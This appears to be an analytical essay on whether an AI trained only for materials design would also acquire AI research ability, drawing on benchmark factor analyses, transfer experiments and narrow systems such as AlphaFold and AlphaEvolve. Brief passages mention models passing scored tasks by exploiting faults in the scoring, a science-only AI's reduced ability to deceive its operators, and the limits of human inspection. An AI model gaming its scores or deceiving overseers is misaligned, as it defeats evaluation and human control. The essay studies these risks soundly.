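| Shared | Reading the literature | Finding which compounds others have made and tested | Finding which training methods others have tried |
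| Shared | Choosing what to try | Ranking candidate compounds | Ranking candidate changes to a model |
| Shared | Writing code and running it on a cluster | DFT and simulations of moving atoms | Small training runs |
| Shared | Training neural networks | Interatomic potentials and networks that predict properties | Small language and image models |
| Shared | Analysing errors | Noticing that a simulation was too short | Noticing that a test was too easy |
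| Shared in part | Predicting results at larger scale | Only for the largest potentials | Before any expensive run |
| Materials only | Physics and chemistry | Judging stability, reactions and the limits of DFT | – |
| Materials only | Synthesis | Choosing ingredients, crucible and temperatures, then making the sample | – |
| Materials only | Measurement | X-ray, electrical and magnetic tests | – |
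| AI only | Pretraining pipelines for language models | – | Collecting, cleaning and mixing text |
| AI only | Building reinforcement learning tasks | – | Writing problems that a computer can score |
| AI only | Training across many thousands of chips | – | Splitting up the model and recovering from failures |
| AI only | Unpublished know-how of AI companies | – | Knowing which settings work and which ideas have failed |

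Most of the tasks that the two fields share are done on a computer. A materials project that starts with a database, uses already trained networks and ends with synthesis in a furnace would not share the task of training them, but it would still share the reading, choosing and coding.

### What a materials researcher would still have to learn

A computational materials scientist who already trains potentials could start on small AI experiments almost immediately. The four AI-only jobs would take longer, though the times given here are rough guesses.

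The pretraining pipeline is the most accessible, because open projects such as Marin and Nanochat show how to build one. A capable researcher could probably train a small language model in a few weeks. Learning to choose and mix data at a specialist's level might take a year of practice, since the effect of a choice often shows only after a training run.

A reinforcement learning task can be simple. In *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), a task for AI research has one function that supplies the starting code and another that applies a proposed change, runs the experiment and returns a score. A good programmer could write such a task in days, but would probably need months to learn to build a large, varied set of tasks that a model cannot pass by exploiting faults in the scoring.

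Training across thousands of chips is further from what materials scientists do. *ILMlip* (2026) reports that the first stage of training for three potentials took a total of 45.7 hours on a single Nvidia B200 chip. A researcher might learn the principles of large-scale training from public papers in a few months, but would need perhaps a year or more on a very large cluster to become good at it. A developer can keep this job out of a system's reach more easily than the other three, because it requires hardware as well as reading.

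The time needed to acquire unpublished know-how is the hardest to estimate. A newcomer at an AI company might pick up the most useful parts in several months. Pires and colleagues say that a new member of their materials group needs months to absorb the context in its publications, theses and internal documents. An outsider would have to rediscover the know-how by experiment, which could take a lot of computing. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) draws on records covering more than 2,600 experiments and 171,000 hours of H100 chip time.

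But some of this experience carries over from one model to another. In the same paper, a language model chose among experiments on a model called Qwen3. Giving it records from three other projects (OLMo3, Marin and Nanochat) reduced the amount it lost through poor choices by 78 per cent. It is unclear how much of the AI companies' private knowledge open records like these would contain.

An AI may learn faster than a person. Zhang and Yakobson's agent took its method for selecting examples from one paper. But experts also helped it, because they knew that the first simulations had been too short and told it the minimum length to use. A materials AI that had a library of AI papers but no expert help might not know which of its assumptions were wrong.

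These estimates support the claim that a materials AI could acquire the knowledge for AI research with little extra practice, as long as the aim is a modest improvement to a small model. Most of the skills needed for that are ones the two fields share. Matching the best human teams on the largest models would take much more practice, much of it on hardware that the developer controls.

### Feedback from a computer and from a laboratory

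An AI experiment usually produces a score that a computer can calculate, such as a model's training time or its accuracy on a test. So an agent can propose a change, run it, read the score and try again without waiting for a person. A developer can also use the scores as rewards to train the agent.

No program can check a new material the way a computer checks a formal proof. Pires and colleagues explain that confirming that a compound is stable takes at least a DFT calculation, and confirming a recipe takes a laboratory and often weeks of work. Simulation can't always settle whether a compound is stable. Their agent found a possible new compound of barium, zirconium and sulphur whose stability depends on a reaction calculated to release 18 millielectronvolts per atom. The typical error in such calculations for sulphides is 83 millielectronvolts per atom, so the agent proposed running the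 reaction in a laboratory.

Automated laboratories shorten the wait. *Automated Materials Data and Knowledge Extraction* (2026) describes one, A-Lab, that made 36 of the 57 new compounds it attempted. *Knowledge-Driven Autonomous Materials Research via Collaborative Multi-Agent and Robotic System* (2026), from the Shenzhen Institutes of Advanced Technology, presents a system in which 19 language-model agents work with robots.

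The number of physical experiments is still small. *Hypothesis-Driven Autonomous Materials Synthesis with Multimodal LLM Agents* (2026) describes a campaign of only 18 experiments. These were enough to find that films of lithium cobalt oxide, a battery material, grow best between 650 and 690 °C, but they provide very little data for training an AI. The 2,600 AI experiments took an average of about 66 chip-hours each, so a company with 1,000 H100 chips could repeat them all in about a week.

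AI research is not the easiest case either. Foster and colleagues say that machine learning research at the frontier "lacks cheap feedback" compared with mathematics or ordinary coding, because testing an idea can take hours or days of GPU time, sometimes far more. Some of the work also has no automatic score. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) distinguishes projects that a program can score from open-ended research, which people have to judge.

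Scoring an AI's ideas doesn't guarantee that the AI learns from the scores, either. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* got its large gains from an evolutionary search, which keeps the best ideas and varies them. The search found better training methods but didn't make the model a better researcher. Reinforcement learning on the same scores led to mode collapse, meaning that the model's ideas lost their variety.

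Even so, AI research ability is probably easier to train than the ability to develop a new material into a working sample, at least for AI improvements that show up in small experiments. The developer of a minimal system will have few laboratory results to train on, and so will be tempted to use tasks that a computer can score, such as writing simulation code, running jobs on a cluster and training potentials. Materials design and AI research share these tasks, so a system that practises them for materials science also practises much of AI research. Using more robots and a fixed program for building potentials would reduce the overlap, but would probably slow progress on materials.

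A materials AI can't finish its project until a person or a robot makes the sample, which gives the developer a chance to inspect the plan first. An AI research project that runs entirely on computers has no such pause unless the developer adds one.

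## How closely scientific and AI research abilities move together in current models

If materials design and AI research involve as many of the same tasks as the comparison above suggests, models that are good at one should usually be good at the other. Researchers have scored hundreds of language models on benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks), so there is plenty of data on how closely abilities in different fields rise together. But few benchmarks test research itself. The nearest stand-ins are graduate-level science questions for scientific ability and programming tasks for AI research ability.

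### One number behind many scores

The simplest reason for scores to rise together is that each model has a single general ability that affects all of them. In this one-factor model, a model's score on a test is

score = *a* + *b* × *g* + error

where *g* is the model's general ability, *a* is a constant for that test (higher if the test is easier), and *b* is a weight for how strongly the test depends on general ability. The error covers luck and any skill that only this test needs.

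Statisticians usually rescale *g* and the scores on each test to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The correlation between two tests is then the product of their weights. Two tests with weights of 0.95 have a correlation of about 0.9, and two with weights of 0.71 have a correlation of about 0.5.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used a version of this model to place 179 AI systems on one scale. They work at Google DeepMind and at Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. A percentage score can't go below 0 or above 100, so they bend the straight line into an S-shaped curve, σ:

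score = σ(α(*C* − *D*))

Here *C* is the system's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the slope of the curve. Multiplying out the bracket gives −α*D* + α*C*, which is again a constant plus a weight times general ability. A system scores 50 per cent when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty.

Ho and colleagues fitted this formula to 1,324 scores on 38 benchmarks. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it accounted for an average of 81 per cent of the variation between systems, even though it describes each system by a single number. They chose a single number for simplicity and don't think it can fully describe a system. Some of the formula's errors form a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real software, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses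 images. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that Anthropic trains its models more heavily for code.

### What factor analyses find

Factor analysis is a way to work out how many underlying abilities are needed to account for a table of scores. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, applied a similar method to the scores of 77 language models on eight benchmarks. They looked for the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between models, then the next best, and so on. The first sum was close to a general average and captured nearly 80 per cent of the variation. The second put most weight on mathematics and code, and the third mainly on programming. Together, the three captured about 97 per cent.

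Those models were weak by current standards, but later studies give similar figures. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) finds that a single factor accounts for 75 per cent of the variance in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports that the first factor accounts for almost 70 per cent, and that up to three factors are larger than random data would produce.

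*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) is the most careful of the recent studies. Zhu fixed the hypotheses and pass marks before the analysis and reported which ones failed. The data came from the leaderboard run by Artificial Analysis, which puts every model through the same tests. Of 421 model configurations (each a model at one setting for how long it reasons), 96 had scores on all twelve benchmarks. The first component captured 79.4 per cent of the variance, and no second factor was larger than chance would produce. The study of 156 models also used Artificial Analysis data, so the two results are not fully independent.

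A share of the variance can be translated into a typical correlation. If every pair of *p* tests has the same correlation *r*, the first component's share is

(1 + (*p* − 1) × *r*) / *p*

With twelve tests, a share of 79.4 per cent corresponds to a correlation of about 0.78. Zhu measured an average rank correlation of 0.79 between pairs of benchmarks.

Epoch AI found a fairly small drop in correlation when the two tests come from different fields. It sorted 15 benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other, and the median rank correlation was 0.79 within a field and 0.68 between fields.

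Not every analysis finds such a dominant factor. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component explains only about half the variance. The share might be lower because the benchmarks are more varied, including tests of video understanding and computer use, or because Epoch had to estimate missing scores.

None of these studies measures how closely the ability to develop a material correlates with the ability to improve an AI, which is the correlation that matters most for a minimal system. Zhu's twelve benchmarks cover academic knowledge, scientific coding, long documents, instruction following, and tasks that resemble paid professional work. A model could do well on all of them without being able to carry out a research project in either field.

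### What a correlation implies for one model

A made-up example shows why the size of the correlation matters. Suppose a model scores 2 standard deviations above average in science, and that science and AI research scores jointly follow a normal distribution (a bell curve in two dimensions). If the correlation is *r*, the model's expected AI research score is 2 × *r* standard deviations above average, and its actual score varies around that with a standard deviation of √(1 − *r*²).

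| Correlation | Expected AI research score | Standard deviation around it | Chance of being below average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.44 | About 2 in 100,000 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.87 | About 12 in 100 |

With a correlation of 0.9, a developer searching existing models for one that was excellent at science but below average at AI research would almost certainly find none. With a correlation of 0.5, about one in eight of the models that excellent at science would be below average at AI research.

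The published correlations lie between these two values, but they probably overstate how closely the abilities are linked among models of the same age, because newer models are better at nearly everything. Epoch AI gives the example of tests by the organisation METR, which measure how long a task an AI can complete and cover models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any benchmark.

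Zhu found that release date accounts for about half the variation in the general factor. Removing the effect of date from every benchmark lowered the first factor's share of the benchmarks' common variance from 74.5 to 59.6 per cent. With only 96 configurations, this drop is very uncertain, and its 95 per cent interval includes zero.

We can roughly estimate how much release date raises the correlation. Suppose release date accounts for half the variation in scores on each of two tests, and the correlation between the tests is 0.79. Among models released at the same time, the correlation would be (0.79 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.58. A model 2 standard deviations above its contemporaries in science would then have about an 8% chance of being below their average in AI research.

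A developer of a minimal system also needs it to be unable to do useful AI research, which is a much stronger condition than being below average. The average current model can already write and run small machine learning experiments. A correlation among models that can all do some AI research gives no estimate of how hard it would be to build such a system.

### Models that developers train for everything

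A more basic problem with applying these correlations to a minimal system is that the calculation treats it as another model from the same population, although its developer would have deliberately trained it differently. The developers of the models in these studies trained them both to answer science questions and to write code, so scores in the two fields would rise together even if the abilities were unrelated. Similarly, school pupils' marks in chemistry and French correlate partly because a good school teaches both well, so the correlation would be a poor guide to the French of a pupil who had only had chemistry lessons.

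Epoch AI describes two possibilities, a "deep" world and a "contingent" one. In the deep world, a single underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, and developers can only raise that ability. In the contingent world, each ability takes separate work, and models are good at many things because customers want that and developers pay for it. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. A minimal system would be impossible in the deep world, but in the contingent world developers could build one by skipping the work on abilities they don't want it to have.

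The variation that remains after removing the general component gives some evidence for the contingent world. In it, Epoch found a second component, only borderline significant, that goes with being good at agentic tasks and bad at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all Anthropic's, so Epoch named it "Claudiness". Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a side effect. Epoch thinks developers' heavy spending on training data for particular industries may be stronger evidence, though another possible explanation for the spending is that such training transfers well.

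Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) compares each model's general index with its indices for software engineering and mathematics. The pattern in the title has partly persisted. Most generations of Claude, including the recent ones, score above their general index in software engineering. In mathematics, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 score within one point of their general index, closer than earlier models did. The scale fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

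The gap could have narrowed because Anthropic put more work into mathematics or because its other training began to carry over to mathematics, and the indices can't show which. They also can't show whether two fields are progressing at the same speed, because the method scales every field to rise at the same overall pace, as Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains. Anthropic was presumably not trying to make its models bad at mathematics, and a developer who was trying might produce a much larger gap, as narrow systems such as AlphaFold already show.

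### Training in one field and testing in another

Researchers train a model in only one field and then test it in another, where any improvement is transfer. This lets them separate explanations that they can't separate from a table of scores alone.

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base, an open model with 14 billion weights, on mathematics problems alone. They did this in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate a larger model's worked solutions. In reinforcement learning, the reward was for a correct final answer. These are the percentages it scored before and after each kind of training:

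| Test | Before training | After reinforcement learning | After supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 60.4 | 87.8 | 85.0 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |

Reinforcement learning and fine-tuning both raised the science score by more than 13 points without any science training. The programming score rose by almost 11 points after reinforcement learning but fell by almost 8 after fine-tuning. Huan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning changed the model's internal representations and word choices less than fine-tuning did, which may be why it preserved other abilities.

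Whether programming improved depended on the training method. But fine-tuning also made the model much worse at following instructions, which a materials AI has to do. Its effect therefore looks more like general damage than a way for a developer who wants an uneven system to remove a chosen ability.

Transfer is also stronger into some fields than others. *When Domains Interact* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model separately on mathematics, science, logic and puzzles. Training on any of the four improved mathematics. Science improved somewhat when the model trained on other subjects, while logic and puzzles hardly improved unless the model practised them directly. Scientific training might leave AI research ability mostly unchanged if that ability responds to training as logic did, but almost any hard training would help if it responds as mathematics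 did. These experiments don't establish which is the case.

Two further results suggest that the subject of the training questions matters less than expected. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes answers and a teacher model corrects them. In *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026), students trained this way on only code or science questions generally got better at mathematics too. Changing the teacher made more difference than changing the subject of the questions. A materials science AI taught by a strong general model might therefore gain some of that model's AI research ability, even if none of the questions mentioned AI.

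*Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (2026) reports that a 122-billion-parameter Qwen model improved on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of longer programming tasks, after training on 363 long tasks that used several tools and involved no software engineering. The trained model formed clearer goals, kept to them and checked its work more than the original did. These habits would help with any long project, including one in materials science or AI research. Without controlled comparisons between kinds of tasks, though, it isn't clear that the habits caused the improvement.

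An experiment by Falck, Sabri and colleagues at a company called Inherent, in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026), comes closest to research itself. They removed result figures from published papers and asked an agent to reproduce each one by running its own experiments within an hour, on a seventh of a chip. The 242 training tasks all came from machine learning papers, while the 68 test tasks came from papers that apply AI to scientific problems. A separate AI judge scored each attempt with a marking scheme written for that task.

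The agent, Faraday, has 27 billion weights and directs GPT-5.5, a far larger model, which writes its code. On the scientific tasks, Faraday did better than the same small model without the training across almost the whole range of scores. It beat both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 60 per cent of the scientific tasks, and on 73 per cent of machine learning tasks like those it trained on. So practice at reproducing machine learning results also helped with scientific papers, though the advantage was smaller there.

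The result is somewhat indirect, for two reasons. Papers that apply AI to science contain a lot of machine learning, so the two sets of tasks overlap. The transfer also ran from AI research to science, whereas the developer of a minimal system is worried about transfer from science to AI research. To measure transfer in that direction, Falck and colleagues would have to train an agent on materials projects and then test it on machine learning papers.

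All of these experiments also began with a model already trained on text about a vast number of subjects. Training in mathematics may have only drawn out scientific and programming ability the model already had. If a developer kept AI research out of a model's data from the start, the model would have much less AI research ability to draw out, so transfer might be weaker.

### Long research projects

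Scores on questions and one-hour tasks may not reflect what matters in a project that lasts for days. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* tested agents on the central questions of two machine learning papers that had not yet been published. One question was how to control the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when a table of data has changed in a way that makes a model's predictions unreliable. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and further credit for chips. Each unpublished paper's authors then reviewed the agent's paper on the same question as they would a submission to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

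The agents did the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, used hundreds of GPU hours and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in mainly to fix one fault in the software around the model, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

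But the authors rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The agents started with ideas similar to the authors' own, then dropped them after small, weak experiments. One planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five. When AI reviewers criticised the design of the research, the agents added caveats and carried on. Both agents finished with more than half of the model budget unspent.

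The researchers repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software and saw nearly all the same failures. Two papers are still a very small sample, and the reviewers, who had spent months on their own answers, knew that an AI had written the work. Developers have since released stronger models. The results don't show how far progress in AI depends on open-ended research of this kind rather than on steadily improving a score, which agents already do well.

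Materials science needs the same judgement about experiments, and Zhang and Yakobson's agent lacked it too. In its system card (the report a developer publishes with a new model) for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic (2026) describes comparable weaknesses in AI research and biology. In AI research, it says the model is not close to replacing its research scientists and engineers, especially senior ones. In biology, it judges that the model can probably speed up expert teams and might replace world-class experts in a few areas. It also considers the model weak at coming up with ideas for open-ended problems and at recovering from serious errors. Claude Opus 4.8 showed similar faults in AI research.

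The comparison is informal, since the assessments used different models and methods. If research judgement is one general skill, however, that is a problem for a minimal system, because training a materials AI until it can choose good experiments and abandon bad ideas would also remove the main weakness that now limits agents in AI research. Those agents already have most of the coding and engineering skills they need. Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, report that AI systems already automate significant parts of AI research, but that no publicly disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors.

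One of Anthropic's risk thresholds covers science and AI research together. It applies to a model that can fully automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of large, first-rate research teams in fields where fast progress could threaten international security or upset the balance of power. Its examples are energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself. Anthropic grouped these fields because fast progress in them could do harm, so the grouping doesn't imply that a model good at one will be good at the rest.

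But Anthropic's main reasons for placing Mythos 5 below the threshold both concern AI research. The model can't replace the company's own researchers, and Anthropic saw no sustained doubling of the pace of its AI progress that it could attribute to AI. Outside testing by METR supported Anthropic's conclusion. AI research is a reasonable proxy for the other fields if the abilities rise together, as they do in current general models, but a minimal system could automate energy research while doing badly on every test of AI research.

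## Narrow scientific systems and their effect on AI progress

General models do well in many fields partly because their developers train them in many fields. A developer can also train a system for one kind of problem. A few of these narrow systems can't do any AI research but have produced results that no human team could match. Their results can still speed up AI progress, because AI developers depend on chips, materials and algorithms that narrow systems may be able to improve.

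### AlphaFold

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Measuring one shape in a laboratory can take months or years. AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind presented in 2020, predicts the shape from the order of the amino acids.

AlphaFold 2 starts by searching databases for similar proteins in other species and lining up their sequences. Two amino acids that touch in the folded protein tend to change together over evolution, because a change in one can make the protein unstable unless the other changes too. One part of the neural network uses the aligned sequences to work out how the amino acids in each pair lie relative to each other, and another part converts this into positions for the atoms. The network then takes its own output as a new input and refines it several times. It also gives each amino acid a confidence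 score from 0 to 100.

DeepMind trained the network on about 170,000 shapes that laboratories had measured and on an earlier version's confident predictions for about 350,000 other sequences. The finished network has about 93 million weights, whereas large language models have many billions.

CASP, a contest that runs every two years, tests such programs on proteins whose measured shapes are still unpublished. Its main score is

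GDT = (*P*₁ + *P*₂ + *P*₄ + *P*₈) / 4

where *P*₁ is the percentage of amino acids that the program places within 1 ångström of their measured position (an ångström is roughly the width of an atom), *P*₂ is the percentage within 2 ångströms, and so on. In 2020, AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4. The organisers treat a score of about 90 as comparable to a laboratory measurement.

AlphaFold 2 usually predicts one fixed shape for a protein, although many proteins move between several, and it is poor at predicting how a single mutation changes a protein's shape. In 2023, Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues compared its predictions with laboratory data. They found that the errors in its most confident predictions were about twice as large as those in good experimental structures, and that about 10 per cent of those confident predictions were substantially wrong. They concluded that a prediction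 is a useful hypothesis that a laboratory still has to check.

AlphaFold 3, from 2024, also predicts how proteins bind to DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs, though it sometimes predicts an ordered structure for a part of a protein that has none. In 2026, DeepMind's sister company Isomorphic Labs claimed that its new system was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on a hard test of drug binding. The company has kept the system private, so outsiders can't check the claim. These newer systems cover more of biochemistry than AlphaFold 2 did, but they are no closer to being able to do AI research.

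AlphaFold needed no general research ability because people had already turned a scientific question into a prediction problem. Biologists had spent decades measuring protein shapes and putting them in a public database, CASP's organisers had devised a fair test, and DeepMind's researchers had designed the network. Biologists still choose which proteins to study, decide whether to believe a prediction and work out what it means for a disease.

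### MatterGen and GNoME

Materials scientists have similar systems but fewer measurements to train them on. *MatterGen* (Zeni, Pinsler and Zügner, 2023) describes a Microsoft system that generates inorganic crystals. It represents a crystal as a repeating box, with the element and position of each atom inside. During training, the developers add random noise to about 600,000 known or simulated crystals, and the network learns to remove it. To make a new crystal, the system starts from a random arrangement and removes noise step by step. Some further training on crystals with known properties lets users request a property, such as strong magnetism.

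Zeni and colleagues report that MatterGen's crystals were more than twice as likely to be both new and stable as those of earlier generators. The atoms in MatterGen's crystals were also more than 15 times closer to the positions where they would settle, though this figure is more than ten times in the paper's 2025 journal version. Most of these tests used density functional theory (DFT) simulations rather than real samples.

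For the journal version, a laboratory made one of the crystals, a compound of tantalum, chromium and oxygen. The team had asked MatterGen for a bulk modulus (a measure of how strongly a material resists compression) of 200 gigapascals, and the sample measured 169. The chemist Mikkel Juelsholt then argued that the sample was a compound first reported in 1972, and that MatterGen's training data included it. In the real material, tantalum and chromium atoms are distributed at random over the same set of sites. A generator that gives every atom a fixed place can produce an ordered version of such a material that looks new in a database search. If Juelsholt is right, the experiment shows that MatterGen can approximately meet a property target, but not that it can discover a material.

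GNoME, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, generates candidate materials mainly by swapping elements in known crystals. It uses a neural network to predict which candidates are stable, checks the most promising ones with density functional theory (DFT), and trains the network on the results. DeepMind reported 2.2 million new structures and selected about 380,000 as the most stable. The materials chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined a sample in 2024 and found little evidence of materials that were at once new, credible and useful. Many were small variations on known compounds, and some contained scarce radioactive elements.

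The criticisms concern steps that GNoME and MatterGen don't perform. These systems generate or rank crystals, while people decide which materials would be useful, how to make them and whether a sample is really new. Later generators cover more kinds of matter. The All-atom Diffusion Transformer, from researchers at Meta and Cambridge in 2025, uses a single network for both molecules and crystals, but it still leaves those decisions to people.

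### Drexler's case for bounded services

AlphaFold and MatterGen each do one job. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) argues that a collection of such systems could do everything people expect of a general agent, without any of them being a general agent.

He begins by distinguishing learning from competence. People call a child intelligent for learning quickly and an expert intelligent for performing well. The two are closely connected in humans, but if a drug stopped a brilliant scientist from forming new long-term memories, the scientist could still solve problems. AI developers routinely separate learning from competence. The training procedure that produced AlphaFold is not part of the released program, and the program learns nothing from the proteins that users give it. Each released version can be fixed software that people test before anyone relies on it.

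Drexler then proposes thinking in terms of services, meaning tasks that a system performs for a user or another program. In his example, a translator might benefit from a vast knowledge of history, chemistry and engineering, but its task is to turn one text into another and then stop. He sees little reason for a program that designs aircraft to contain the machinery for developing AI as well. When people need a new ability, a separate development service can build and test a new system for it.

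Drexler's account supports the idea of a minimal system, because it explains how a system could be extremely good at materials design while having no means of extending itself. But his collection of services can still do AI research. It is general because it includes a service that develops new services, and developing them is AI research. A developer who wants nothing in the collection to do AI research has to leave that service out, and then people have to build each new materials system themselves.

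Drexler also explains why automated AI research needs no self-modifying agent. The work consists of loosely connected jobs, such as improving training algorithms, building benchmarks, searching for network architectures and designing chips. None of them requires competence in everything, so developers can automate them separately. Combining them in one agent would not make any of them easier, and developers would also have to make the parts work as a single system. Ordinary development also lets developers combine data from many copies of a system, train an improved version centrally and test it before release.

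If developers automate each job in this way, Drexler expects progress at a pace with "no obvious limits", which he thinks people could readily control. His claim about control is more doubtful than his claim about pace. The approach he describes gives people convenient places to inspect the work, but it doesn't ensure that they will do so when inspection slows them down.

AI companies have since departed from his design by selling general language models that each provide many services. His design may still be workable, but a developer who chooses specialised systems gives up the convenience of starting with a model that already has most of the knowledge the job requires.

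### An AI trained only on science

STEM AI, the science-only model in Evan Hubinger's 2020 overview, falls between a narrow system and a general model. Its developer uses transparency tools, which are methods for reading a network's internal workings, to check that it isn't reasoning about anything outside science, engineering and mathematics.

Hubinger mainly wanted to avoid building an AI that models people. A system with little information about human behaviour would be less able to deceive its operators, and could still be useful for protein folding or nanotechnology. He thought the technology it produced might give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, so the proposal could in principle be strong enough for a pivotal task.

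Restricting an AI to certain sciences does much less to prevent AI research than to keep it from thinking about people. Training a neural network is a problem in engineering and mathematics, which an AI can study without thinking about people. Hubinger noticed a related problem, that a model thinking only about permitted subjects could still create other models that think about forbidden ones. To prevent this, the developer would have to exclude machine learning from the permitted sciences and check that the system doesn't rediscover it.

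Hubinger also argued that because STEM AI stays safe by not thinking about people, it can't help make AI systems do what people want. Its inventions might make powerful AI easier to build while leaving that problem unsolved. He suggested reducing this danger by giving the system projects that might help with alignment, such as simulating a whole brain, but he was unsure this would work.

### Who chooses the questions

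AlphaFold solved a problem that biologists had been working on for about fifty years. A pivotal task would involve many questions that nobody has asked yet, and somebody would have to choose the questions and combine the answers, as with Karnofsky's collection of specialised AIs. For example, somebody working on self-replicating nanosystems might have to realise that a joint keeps failing because of an earlier choice of catalyst.

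People may not manage this within the three months to two years Yudkowsky expects, and handing it to an AI would bring back the general ability the developer hoped to avoid.

How long people would take depends less on the total number of decisions than on how many must be made one after another. Suppose a project needs 2,000 decisions and each takes a team one day. If every decision depends on the one before, the project takes about five and a half years. If enough teams work in parallel and the longest chain of dependent decisions is 200, it takes less than seven months.

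The best reply is that a narrow system can also do the coordinating. A program that coordinates the design of molecular machines needs knowledge of how molecular parts affect one another, but not of how to train a language model. People could set its goals and approve each major change of plan. In a project that needs physical samples, they could often do this while waiting for lab work to finish.

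The reply works well for a company developing a battery, because its own chemists can do the coordination. It is weaker for a pivotal task, where the designs might be too complicated for people to judge however much time they have. The coordinator would then have to be an AI with research judgement, which would also help with AI research. The narrow design would keep some of its value, since the coordinator might still know nothing about neural networks, but it would then depend on the coordinator lacking that knowledge rather than lacking the ability to do research.

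### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that searches for better computer programs, is the best documented of the systems whose results help AI developers. It does this narrow job with general-purpose language models. The system described in *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) used two versions of Gemini 2.0, which Google has since replaced.

The search works as follows:

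1. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a function that scores any new version.
2. The system picks an earlier program from its database, along with some others as inspiration, and puts them in a prompt with their scores.
3. A language model proposes changes to the code.
4. The system runs the new program, starting with quick, easy tests so that it can drop bad versions early, and calculates the score.
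5. It stores the program and score in the database, which keeps a variety of good programs rather than just the best one.
6. It repeats steps 2 to 5, often thousands of times.

In mathematics, the search found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. The best general method since 1969 had needed 49. AlphaTensor, an older and truly narrow system built for such problems, had found a method that uses 47, but it works only in arithmetic with two numbers, 0 and 1.

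Google also used AlphaEvolve to choose which machine in a data centre should run each new job. The problem is that a machine can run out of memory while much of its processing power is still free. The system found this rule:

score = −(*c* + *m* + *m*/*c* + *c*/*m*)

Here *c* is the share of a machine's free processing power that the job would take, and *m* is the share of its free memory. The job goes to a machine with a high score. Suppose a job would take half of each on machine A, but 20 per cent of the free processing power and 80 per cent of the free memory on machine B. Machine A scores higher, at −3 against −5.25 for machine B. The last two terms penalise an uneven fit, so the rule avoids using up one resource on a machine while the other sits unused. Novikov and colleagues report that the rule recovers an average of 0.7 per cent of Google's computing resources worldwide.

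In another search, AlphaEvolve sped up a kernel, a small program that does one operation very fast on a chip. This kernel multiplies large grids of numbers during Gemini's training by splitting them into smaller pieces. AlphaEvolve found a better rule for choosing the size of the pieces, which made the kernel 23 per cent faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1 per cent. A separate search sped up FlashAttention, a kernel that many language models use, by 32 per cent in one model that Google runs for users.

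Google DeepMind's public announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), gives the same figures as the technical paper for data centres, the Gemini kernel and training time. They differ on the staff time saved by the search, with kernel work falling from weeks to days in the announcement but from months to days in the paper. All of these numbers come from Google, which hasn't released enough detail for outsiders to check the savings.

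Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that in two days the system found better rules for deciding what a computer keeps in its fast memory, work that had previously taken people months. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest transformers, a type of model used for language, and the model also improved. The chemistry software company Schrödinger used it to make its machine-learned potentials about four times faster to train and to run. This speedup directly helps materials science, and it is also a faster way to train a neural network. AlphaEvolve has been generally available to Google Cloud customers since July 2026, according to an update to a post by Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025).

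Other companies and researchers run similar searches. *KernelEvolve* (2025) reports that a Meta system made kernels between 1.2 and 17 times faster than standard PyTorch versions and cut development time from weeks to hours. PyTorch is a general toolkit, so the largest gains are partly due to an easy comparison. The system's kernels were only competitive with those that experts had written by hand.

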